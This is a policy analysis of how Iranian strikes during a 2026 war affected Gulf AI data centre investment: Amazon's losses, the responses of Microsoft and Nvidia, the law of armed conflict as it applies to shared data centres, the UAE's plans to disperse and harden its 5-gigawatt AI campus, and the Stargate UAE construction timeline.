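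The threat alone worried investors. MEED's *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) described it as a new policy risk for $153 billion of planned projects. But Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, saw a possible advantage for Gulf technology companies. A tax on American builders might leave more of the market to G42 and Humain. Both would still depend on American chips, which Washington could restrict more easily than it could tax a foreign company.

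Rainey (2026) noted in *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies* that the threat came after a bad midterm election for Republicans and the discovery that Nvidia chips had reached China despite American restrictions. Just Security had predicted in July that scrutiny of the Gulf deals would grow if control of Congress changed. By November, Morrison Foerster was reporting expectations of intense congressional oversight of how the administration handled chip diversion. Committees can demand the staff analysis that Warren requested and question officials in public, but reversing the July rule through legislation would require Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

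The election also made it harder to predict where companies will build. Daly and Cooper reported that anger over data centers and electricity prices helped elect Democrats who had promised to restrain the industry. Tougher rules at home could make the Gulf more attractive, even if the same politicians want stricter controls on exports to it. But on November 19, the Senate approved a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines. If the House passes it and it speeds up projects, companies will have less reason to accept the danger of building near Iran.

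### G42's April deadline

G42's approval is temporary because Emirati officials have said it will become an American company. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that American investors would own most of it. Under the July rule, G42 and Core42 must apply to keep their approved status if they do not become American companies by April 6, 2027. BIS would then decide case by case.

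The rule does not define an American company for this purpose. A new headquarters and a majority of American shareholders would probably give Washington more legal authority over G42, as Just Security suggested. But Sheikh Tahnoun might still run the company if he kept special voting rights or the right to appoint its directors. The risk of diversion will therefore depend more on the details of the ownership agreement than on the company's official nationality.

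American ownership would not reduce the physical danger to data centers and might increase it, because Iran has threatened companies with American shareholders. Selling most of G42 to American investors could satisfy Washington but also give Iran a stronger reason to attack G42's data centers.

The deadline may also come too late to give Washington much influence over the first phase of the campus. G42 has nearly nine months from the start of the rule to import as many chips as it can buy, and it does not have to return them if its approval expires. The new Congress, which takes office in January, will have only three months to examine the arrangement before BIS must extend it, replace it or let it end.

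## How the American companies responded

A July 2026 export rule let eight American companies bring AI chips into the UAE without a license, but each still had to decide whether to build there. Amazon, which had lost several data centers in the war, told its customers to move their workloads out of the UAE and Bahrain while it finished a new cloud region in Saudi Arabia. Microsoft also went ahead with a Saudi region, and its president called for international rules to protect data centers. An Nvidia executive said the war had made Gulf customers more eager to build.

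The companies' spending, opening dates and reports to shareholders show better than their public statements how worried they were. Whatever its engineers think, a company that wants Gulf customers, investors or permits has good reason to sound committed.

### What the war cost Amazon

Amazon's advice to customers became firmer as the outage went on. At the end of April, according to Tom's Hardware, AWS "strongly" recommended that customers in the UAE move everything they could still reach, although some of their software was running normally. Amazon repeated the request in a statement on Bahrain and said that many customers were already operating from other parts of the world. The advice sent customers to other AWS regions, where they would continue to pay Amazon, which limited its cost to the company.

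Amazon also waived a month's charges in both regions, which Network World's *Amazon waives entire month’s AWS charges after Iranian drone attack* (2026) called "a highly unusual move". Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026) put the waiver's value at about $150 million. AWS averaged $12.5 billion in monthly sales that quarter, so if $150 million was a normal month's bill, the two regions brought in about 1.2 percent of its revenue. At that rate, nine months without billing would cost Amazon about $1.35 billion, not counting what the same customers now pay elsewhere.

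Amazon's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its legally required quarterly report, records $447 million of "other operating expense" for January to March. It lists charges for "damaged data centers in the Middle East" first among the causes but does not give their amount. The same line includes other write-downs and was $308 million a year earlier, so the damage recorded by the end of March was probably well below $447 million. Even the full $447 million is about 3 percent of AWS's operating income for the quarter and less than Amazon was spending each day on new equipment and buildings.

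The report covers the period to March 31, so it may leave out much of the cost of losing the second Bahrain zone. Later damage did not noticeably hurt AWS's results either. AWS's operating income rose from $14.2 billion in the first quarter to $16.6 billion in the second (Amazon, 2026), while both Gulf regions were largely out of service.

Amazon can therefore afford to wait in the UAE and Bahrain, and its shareholders have little reason to demand that it leave. The accounts do not measure what the outage cost its customers, some of whom permanently lost data.

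In September, AWS said that it remained committed to customers in both countries and was working with the authorities to restore its services, Haranas reported. Until AWS gives a reopening date or a budget, the statement is only weak evidence that it will rebuild at its previous scale.

### Amazon's Saudi plans

Amazon said on August 31 that its first Saudi cloud region was on track to open in December 2026. The planned investment, more than $5.3 billion, was the same as before the war. A causeway connects Saudi Arabia to Bahrain, and Iran had fired on both countries during the war. The announcement discusses training, jobs and data sovereignty but does not mention the attacks. Two weeks later, AWS announced that it could not recover the data held only in Bahrain.

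The AI Zone in Riyadh, which Amazon is developing with Humain, is harder to assess. In November 2025 AWS and Humain planned to install up to 150,000 AI chips there, including Nvidia's and Amazon's own Trainium chips. Humain's chief executive called it the start of a "multi-gigawatt journey". The August statement promised up to 50 megawatts by 2028 and called this part of an expanded partnership. Developing Telecoms' *AWS expands Humain AI Zone plans, Saudi Arabia cloud region on track* also described it as an expansion.

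But 50 megawatts would give 150,000 chips only a third of a kilowatt each, and a GB300 needs 2 to 3 kilowatts, so a site of that size could power roughly 17,000 to 25,000 GB300s. Either the 50 megawatts are a first stage, or Amazon and Humain have reduced the plan without announcing it.

If they did reduce it, the war is only one possible reason. American export licensing, the power supply or a lack of customers could also have limited the first stage. The August statement does not explain the figure, so it does not show whether Iranian drones made Amazon more cautious.

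### Microsoft's request for rules

Microsoft had committed $15.2 billion to the UAE for 2023 to 2029, but it had already spent part of that when the war began, so the total does not measure how much more it was willing to risk. Its plans in Saudi Arabia are better evidence. According to a headline carried with Asharq Al-Awsat's *AWS to Launch First Cloud Infrastructure Region in Saudi Arabia in December* (2026), Microsoft would make its own Saudi cloud region available in November, eight months after the first strikes on Amazon.

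Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said the attacks would influence how the company designs data centers in areas prone to conflict. Briefly's *Microsoft hints at bit bunkers for war zones*, a summary of an article in The Register, suggested that this could mean armored buildings. Microsoft already had data centers in the UAE, Qatar and Israel, all within Iran's reach. Stronger walls might stop debris or a small drone but would not protect the power lines outside.

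Smith also wanted international rules to protect civilian infrastructure, including data centers. He had made a similar appeal in February 2017, when he proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention" at a cybersecurity conference in San Francisco. Fortune (2017) reported that under this plan, governments would promise not to hack civilians or stockpile software flaws for spying, and would work with companies to identify threats. Governments never adopted such a treaty. His new request concerns attacks with bombs and drones, which the law of armed conflict already covers.

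### When civilians and soldiers share a data center

Under that law, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, explains how the rule applies to data centers. To count as a military objective, a building must "make an effective contribution to military action" through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time.

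A data center with mostly civilian customers can meet both conditions. If an army runs its targeting software in one hall, the building may be a lawful target even though a bank and a hospital use the other halls. Even then, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and the attacker must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

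The second condition is harder to apply to a cloud than to a bridge or an arms factory, because a cloud provider may be able to move an army's software to another country within minutes. UNIDIR argues that the assessment of military advantage must not depend on whether such backups exist. This is debatable, because the condition requires a definite advantage, and an attacker may gain very little if the software restarts in Frankfurt minutes later.

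UNIDIR found no public information showing whether the damaged Amazon sites were directly supporting military operations. The IRGC's claim that the Bahrain site hosted American military work would matter legally if it were true and the work contributed to the fighting. Storing a contractor's payroll records would probably not count as such a contribution.

Iran's later threat to attack companies with American shareholders is much easier to judge, because ownership is not part of the test for a military objective. A data center that serves only Emirati shops and schools does not become one just because Microsoft owns part of its operator.

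The law also requires defending governments to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under their control from the effects of attacks. UNIDIR leaves open whether this means keeping military and civilian data centers physically separate, and how governments and companies should divide the work of protecting the data centers. Separate buildings would give civilian sites stronger legal protection and remove an excuse for attacking them, but military customers would lose some of the low cost and flexibility that attract them to commercial clouds.

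Lawyers disagree about whether data can be a lawful target, which affects whether an army may destroy a building to erase the records inside. A data center's employees are civilians, but they can lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. UNIDIR does not say whether keeping a shared data center running would count, and the engineers who work there may not know whether any of the servers they repair belong to a military customer.

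Microsoft's own business complicates Smith's appeal. The EFF (2026), an American digital rights group, described allegations that Israeli military and intelligence units had used Microsoft's Azure cloud for mass surveillance and to support AI-assisted targeting in Gaza. If the allegations are correct, this use could affect the legal status of the particular buildings involved, but it would not make every Azure data center a lawful target.

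The main weakness in the existing law is that outsiders cannot tell which data centers serve armies. A new treaty that only declared civilian data centers off limits would have the same problem. A treaty would be more useful if it required companies to keep military work out of protected buildings and allowed someone to check, but companies that sell to armed forces might not welcome those terms.

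Microsoft has backed a narrower idea, the Digital Emblem, which would identify the computer systems of hospitals and relief organizations much as a red cross identifies an ambulance. Microsoft's *Making humanitarian protection visible in cyberspace* includes the data centers that support those systems among the infrastructure that attackers can struggle to tell apart. The emblem is a machine-readable signal meant to prevent mistakes in cyber operations. It would do little to protect a data center from a drone, and most customers in an ordinary cloud region would not qualify for it.

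### Nvidia and the Stargate partners

Marc Domenech, Nvidia's regional vice president, denied in May that the war had slowed investment in "sovereign AI", systems that a country keeps under its own laws and control. "I think it's the opposite," he said, according to Essaid's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war*. He thought people now understood how important such systems were.

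Domenech was speaking for Nvidia, which has much less to lose from an attack than the owner of a data center because it is paid for a chip even if a drone later destroys it. Still, at least one sale is consistent with his remark. In March, the month of the first strikes, Nvidia completed a major agreement to supply Blackwell Ultra chips to Aleria, an Emirati AI company whose parent group Sheikh Tahnoun chairs.

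Aleria's chief executive, Eric Leandri, said the company had first thought of building one center but now had to divide the system among several, mainly for security. Paul Bloch, who co-founded the American data storage company DDN, expected customers to use several sites that could take over from one another. Both men sell such systems. But because spreading equipment over several sites costs more, Aleria's decision is better evidence of concern than a general statement would be.

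Sovereign AI protects customers if a foreign supplier withdraws its service. But it also keeps sensitive records within range of Iranian strikes, as did the data residency rules that stopped some of Amazon's customers from moving their data abroad in March.

Stargate UAE, whose partners include OpenAI and Oracle, was still going ahead in September. That is weak evidence that the two companies were confident in the project, because G42 is carrying most of the construction risk.

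OpenAI also has large sources of computing elsewhere. In the first quarter of 2026 it expanded a $38 billion agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years, according to Amazon's quarterly report. The $138 billion total is more than four times the $30 billion usually quoted for Stargate UAE. The comparison is rough because the first figure is a customer's spending and the second is a construction cost, but it suggests that OpenAI could lose the Abu Dhabi site and still keep most of its computing.

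There is less public evidence of how the war affected Google's and xAI's plans. xAI's largest announced project in the region is in Saudi Arabia, where a delay could be due to the war, the licensing system or xAI's own priorities.

### Developers and investors

Pure Data Centre Group, a British company that builds data centers and leases them to hyperscalers, paused planned investments in the Middle East because of the continuing uncertainty, Tech Newsday reported. This was a pause on money not yet spent rather than a withdrawal, but it shows that at least one developer with a direct interest in Gulf construction did not think the risk was worth taking in the spring of 2026.

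Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm, confirmed its $20 billion AI partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Iran had stopped Qatar's gas production during the war, so Brookfield must have known the danger. Yet such partnerships usually commit money project by project, so Brookfield could confirm the total and still reject any site that looked too exposed.

Saudi companies also announced new projects. The Saudi communications ministry (MCIT) said Al Moammar Information Systems planned to spend $1.2 billion to bring its data centers to 192 megawatts. NHC Innovation planned an $800 million site that could grow to 65 megawatts by 2033. These companies have fewer alternatives than Amazon or Brookfield, so their plans are better evidence of Saudi demand than of how foreign investors see the risk.

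Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*, reported that a speaker at a June forum said major companies "aren't going to walk away" from Gulf investment. That forecast has held up so far for the largest companies. But by September, Al-Monitor's *What does Amazon war damage mean for Gulf cloud expansion?* (2026) described the damage as casting doubt on multibillion-dollar investments in the region. Both accounts can be right, because a company can keep its existing projects while hesitating over the next one.

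### Why most companies stayed

Money already spent probably explains part of the pattern. A company that has paid for most of a building may gain by finishing it even if it would not start the same project today. Amazon announced its Saudi region in March 2024 and planned to open it in 2026, so much of the spending must have come before the war or soon after it began. Pure's decision to pause only new investments also fits this explanation. Amazon's plan for 50 megawatts by 2028 fits less well, because most of that work is still ahead.

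Gulf money explains Stargate UAE well and may have helped keep Brookfield in Qatar. It does not explain Amazon's Saudi region, which Amazon describes as its own planned investment.

Amazon can evidently still find places to build at home, so a shortage of power in the United States does not explain its choice either. In 2026 alone, Amazon committed to invest about $18 billion in Louisiana data centers, more than three times the cost of the Saudi region, and its capital spending for the year is expected to reach $220 billion. The shortage may matter more for a developer that wants a gigawatt in one place. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that people underestimate "how scarce the compute capacity" is. That scarcity is a reason to build wherever possible, including in the Gulf.

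Local demand explains the Saudi cloud regions better. Saudi banks and government agencies may have to keep some records in the kingdom, and in that case Amazon could not store those records in Louisiana. Amazon named the telecoms group stc and the travel company Almosafer among the Saudi organizations that will run AI work on AWS. If Amazon stayed away, a competitor such as Microsoft could take those customers. A company seeking this business would build in Saudi Arabia even if it thought an attack was fairly likely, as long as the possible loss was small compared with the business it would gain.

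The same motive does not apply to training frontier models, which a company can do almost anywhere with enough power. Amazon's and Microsoft's decisions to open Saudi cloud regions are therefore weak evidence that they would put their most important training clusters in the Gulf. The decisions give some support to Soliman's argument that the region can remain an AI center, but Winter-Levy objected to critical computing there, not to every local data center.

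The companies' confidence in a lasting peace is harder to judge. Amazon was telling customers to leave Bahrain while it prepared to open in Saudi Arabia. It may think Saudi Arabia is safer, or it may have gone ahead because its region there was nearly finished. Rebuilding in Bahrain would be a better test, since Amazon would be putting new money into a place where Iran has already destroyed its data centers.

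## The UAE's revised plan for its AI campus

On September 11, 2026, Reuters reported that the UAE was quietly revising its plans for the 5-gigawatt campus because of the war. The project would probably become a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site in Abu Dhabi. The full Reuters report, carried by The Straits Times, relied on six unnamed people, who said Emirati officials had begun their review soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors.

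The six included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives who knew of the discussions. Four of them described the move to several sites. Two said construction of the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Reuters uses "first phase" to mean all of Stargate UAE, so the first gigawatt would stay beside Al Dhafra Air Base and the network of sites would replace the other 4 gigawatts. The title of Stan's *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (2026) is misleading, because $30 billion is the usual cost estimate for the part that would stay.

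G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" in line with the standards for critical infrastructure, but did not elaborate. The reply neither confirms nor denies the report. Both accounts could be true if the first buildings are on schedule while the plans for later ones change. Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect costs and completion dates.

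The Reuters report is credible, partly because the UAE is also reconsidering other projects. *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026) reported that Dubai might put parts of its new airport below ground to guard against attack. But the six people Reuters cited described discussions rather than an approved design, and Reuters had fewer sources for some measures than for others.

### Several sites instead of one

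Spreading the computing across several sites limits how much an attacker can destroy at once. Suppose Iran sends 20 drones, defenders stop 95 percent of them, and a single hit shuts down a whole site. The results for one campus and for five equal sites are as follows.

| | One campus | Five sites, four drones at each | Five sites, all 20 drones at one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one hit | 64% | 64% | 64% |
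| Chance of losing all capacity | 64% | 0.02% | None |
| Average share of capacity lost | 64% | 19% | 13% |

The chance of a hit is the same in every case, but the average loss is much smaller with five sites. The example exaggerates the benefit, since one drone would probably not shut down a whole campus. The UAE could get some of this protection by dividing the power and cooling systems within the original site.

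The calculation also assumes that the defenses are as good at each of five sites as at one. Each site would need its own radar, crews and stock of interceptors, and the UAE may not be able to supply them all. If shortages reduced the interception rate to 80 percent, an attack with four drones at each site would shut down 59 percent of capacity on average, nearly as much as at the single campus. Iran would still have only about a 7 percent chance of shutting down all five sites at once.

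Every new site also needs a substation and fiber-optic cables, which are hard to guard along their whole length. Atalan argued that defending a data center must include protecting the networks that connect it to the world. Five sites joined in a ring could all still communicate after one cable was cut, but two cuts could separate some of them from the rest.

Smaller sites would be hard to hide. The research group Epoch AI tracks the construction of large data centers partly through satellite images. Its *OpenAI Stargate UAE* dates the start of land clearing at the Abu Dhabi site to June 9, 2025, less than a month after the project was announced. Iran could watch for the same signs of construction elsewhere in the UAE.

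No one has published an estimate of what the extra land, power connections and staff would cost. Finding tenants for more sites could be harder than paying for them. Winston Ma, the New York University professor who reported Witkoff's "risk premium" remark, expected American cloud companies to spread their own risk around the world. Without long-term commitments from them, he told Bloomberg, the largest Gulf projects could become "high-tech real estate with empty servers".

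### Concrete, tunnels and mountains

Blast-resistant concrete, which only one of Reuters' sources mentioned, can protect servers from debris and from a drone that explodes outside. It is much less useful against a direct hit by a ballistic missile, which can carry ten times as much explosive as a typical attack drone. Iran may well use missiles against data centers. In July, satellite images showed damage to two Amazon data centers in Bahrain after Iran said it had hit them with missiles, according to the Bloomberg report *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, by Fattah, El Chmouri and colleagues. AWS did not mention a July attack in its public notices, but the images are good evidence of one.

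The same report gives the only published estimate of what stronger buildings would cost. Integrated Security Systems, which sells blast-proof panels, said that features such as perimeter walls and protection for servers could add 5 to 7 percent to the cost of a data center. Epoch AI estimates that the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi will cost $37.9 billion, including chips. If the percentage applies to that total, the features would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion. If it applies only to the roughly 30 percent not spent on computing equipment, they would cost about $570 million to $800 million.

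Even the lower figure would noticeably increase the war's cost to the owner. In the Carnegie model, a short war makes a gigawatt of capacity in the UAE worth about $1.7 billion less than one in the United States, before any spending on protection. A company that sells panels has an interest in making them look affordable, and its estimate does not appear to include tunnels or air defense.

Earth and rock give better protection than walls, and the authorities are considering putting some of the facilities underground. But nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, so even underground, a 100-megawatt hall has to get rid of about 100 megawatts of heat. The equipment that releases this heat into the air normally stands at the surface, along with the substation. An attack on that equipment could stop the computers without damaging them. Burying the computers would still be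 a large improvement, because the owner would lose weeks or months of work instead of billions of dollars in chips.

Two of the sources said officials were also considering mountain sites for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Most of the UAE is flat desert, so the options are mostly in the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast. Both emirates are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, which would leave less time to react to a launch, although thick rock would make up for much of that. Tunneling is probably too slow and expensive for several gigawatts of data centers, but it could suit a small government one. Moving military data there could also give Iran less reason to attack the commercial sites, if Iran believed the data had moved.

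### Backup power and cooling

One of Reuters' sources said the new plan would likely include backup systems along with the stronger concrete. Backup systems could keep an AI campus running after a strike on a distant power plant.

At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Fully protecting the whole campus against the loss of the grid would require building spare power plants on that scale and keeping them supplied with fuel.

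A smaller system would still be useful. Batteries and generators that run for an hour would let operators save a training run and shut down the chips safely. A few megawatts of backup power could keep a hospital's or a ministry's software running while less urgent work stopped. Spare chillers and transformers, stored away from the main equipment, would shorten repairs. This could matter more than the number of generators, because Amazon's damaged sites have been out of service for months.

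Atalan adds stronger fire suppression to the list. Water from firefighting caused some of the damage at Amazon's sites, so systems that put out a fire without flooding the servers might save more equipment than thicker walls would.

### Interceptors and jamming

Three of the sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. These are the only listed measures that can stop a weapon before it hits, and they protect the cooling and power equipment as well as the data halls.

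Defenders need different interceptors for different threats. Missiles designed to stop ballistic missiles are very expensive to use against cheap drones, and an attacker can keep sending drones until the defenders run low on interceptors. Guns and small interceptor drones cost far less per shot but have a short range, so each site needs its own.

Jamming costs little per use and can block the radio link to a drone's pilot or the satellite signals the drone uses to navigate. It works less well on a drone that steers with internal motion sensors or by comparing camera images with a stored map, and it does little against a ballistic missile. A jammed drone eventually comes down, which is a small problem in open desert but a serious one in a city, where jamming may also interfere with aircraft and phones.

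The UAE's forces would presumably operate most of this equipment, so its cost might not appear in the project's accounts. But defending data centers would still compete for money with protecting airports, power stations and people.

### Training across several sites

Inference suits a dispersed network, because a small group of chips in one building can answer a user's request without contacting any other site.

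Training connects many more chips. In the usual method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works on a different batch of text. After each step, the groups combine the changes they calculated so the copies stay identical. If the groups are at different sites, they have to send those changes between sites, often every few seconds.

For two sites in a country the size of the UAE, the capacity of the link between them matters much more than its length. If a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, one full set of changes at two bytes per parameter is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. A link that carries 10 terabits per second takes 1.6 seconds to move it. Light covers 100 kilometers of fiber in about half a millisecond, so the delay due to distance is more than 3,000 times smaller.

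Whether 1.6 seconds is a long time depends on how fast the chips finish a step. Suppose two 100-megawatt sites hold 100,000 chips between them, and each chip does a quadrillion useful calculations per second. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), so the chips need 1.2 seconds for a step of 20 million tokens. If they then wait 1.6 seconds for the exchange to finish, they are idle more than half the time.

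The example leaves out several ways to shorten each step. Chips can start sending some changes while they are still calculating others, and with perfect overlap each step would take 1.6 seconds instead of 2.8. Developers can also compress the changes or buy more network capacity. At 100 terabits per second, the exchange would take 0.16 seconds.

It also leaves out some difficulties. With five sites in a ring, the standard way of combining changes requires each site to send about 3.2 terabytes, which takes 2.6 seconds. Very large models do not fit on one chip, so neighboring chips also exchange partial results many times within each step. A delay of half a millisecond matters in those exchanges, and developers keep those chips in the same building. A slow or damaged site can delay all the others.

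Companies have shown that these problems are manageable. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI data centers in Wisconsin and Georgia, roughly 700 miles apart, to work on the same training jobs. Abu Dhabi and the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah are much closer together. But Microsoft owns an extensive private fiber network and was not expecting anyone to attack the cables.

Developers can also share changes less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Sharing once every 100 steps would reduce the share of time spent waiting in the example from more than half to just over 1 percent. It would also let the other sites keep training for a while after a cable was cut. But the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the finished model slightly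 worse. Most public tests have also used models far smaller than a trillion parameters.

A dispersed UAE network could therefore still train large models, but training would be somewhat slower and need more cabling. Developers with a choice would probably prefer a single large site for their biggest runs and use the network for inference and smaller training jobs. If the first gigawatt stays on one site, it would be the obvious place in the UAE for the biggest runs.

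### How far the redesign answers the critics

By considering these measures, the UAE has accepted that its original design was too exposed. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary".

The redesign follows Mohammed Soliman's advice to spread out the capacity and defend it, but does not accept Sam Winter-Levy and Christopher Chivvis's broader argument that critical data centers belong outside the Gulf. Every possible site is still within range of Iranian drones and missiles. The sites would also share a national power grid and a limited supply of interceptors, so a long war could damage several of them in the same week, as happened to Amazon's zones.

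The plan is also weakest on the critics' main concern. It would disperse data centers that are mostly unbuilt but leave the first gigawatt in one place. Epoch AI estimates that this site will eventually have the computing power of about 2 million H100s. Walls and air defenses could make it safer, but it would remain one of the most valuable targets in the country.

The other 4 gigawatts might become less objectionable if they served mainly local and regional users. Losing a site would then harm the UAE more than the United States, and American developers would have less reason to depend on that capacity for training. But several gigawatts would far exceed the modest chip exports that Winter-Levy accepted in 2025, and an operator with enough fiber could later use the same network for training.

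Spreading the chips across more sites does nothing to prevent their diversion and could make it harder to detect, because American officials would have more buildings to inspect and more shipments to follow. Under the July export rule, Washington approves companies rather than particular buildings, so G42 appears free to divide its chips among new sites without asking for permission each time.

### Whether the first 200 megawatts are running

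As of December 5, 2026, no company had publicly confirmed that the first 200 megawatts were in operation. The project could still meet the original 2026 target given in OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*, but less than a month remained.

The more precise target date has slipped. In December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads the Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, said the 200 megawatts would be ready in the third quarter of 2026. Kamel (2025) reported in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* that more than 5,000 people were then working on the site. By June the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, said it was on track for the fourth quarter.

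A delay of about three months is small for a project whose builders worked through a war. Fattah and colleagues reported that construction continued after the builders added measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting. Late equipment, late chips or ordinary construction problems could also explain the delay. Epoch AI notes that a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, fell more than a year behind schedule and was also due in December 2026.

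Epoch AI's page lists the first two buildings as operational on December 1, 2026, but that date is a projection. The latest satellite image on the page dates from November 16, 2025, when both buildings were only partly complete. The page, updated on November 23, 2026, still listed the site's current capacity as zero and its status as under construction. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, published in late October, also described the 200 megawatts as a future milestone and gave no date for it.

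The November 2025 image also casts doubt on the UAE Embassy's figure of 500 megawatts for 2026. Each building is designed for about 100 megawatts, so reaching 500 would take five, but Epoch AI saw no clear sign that work had begun on a third. It estimates that the first two will take about a year and a half to build, so three more were unlikely to be finished by the end of 2026.

At the same pace, the rest of the gigawatt would be ready in roughly January 2028, Epoch AI's central estimate. This assumes that work on the other eight buildings started over several months from about December 2025. If the war or the redesign delayed the start until early 2027, the buildings would not be ready before mid-2028. A mid-2028 finish would still meet G42's target, since in October 2025 the company expected the full gigawatt to take three years.
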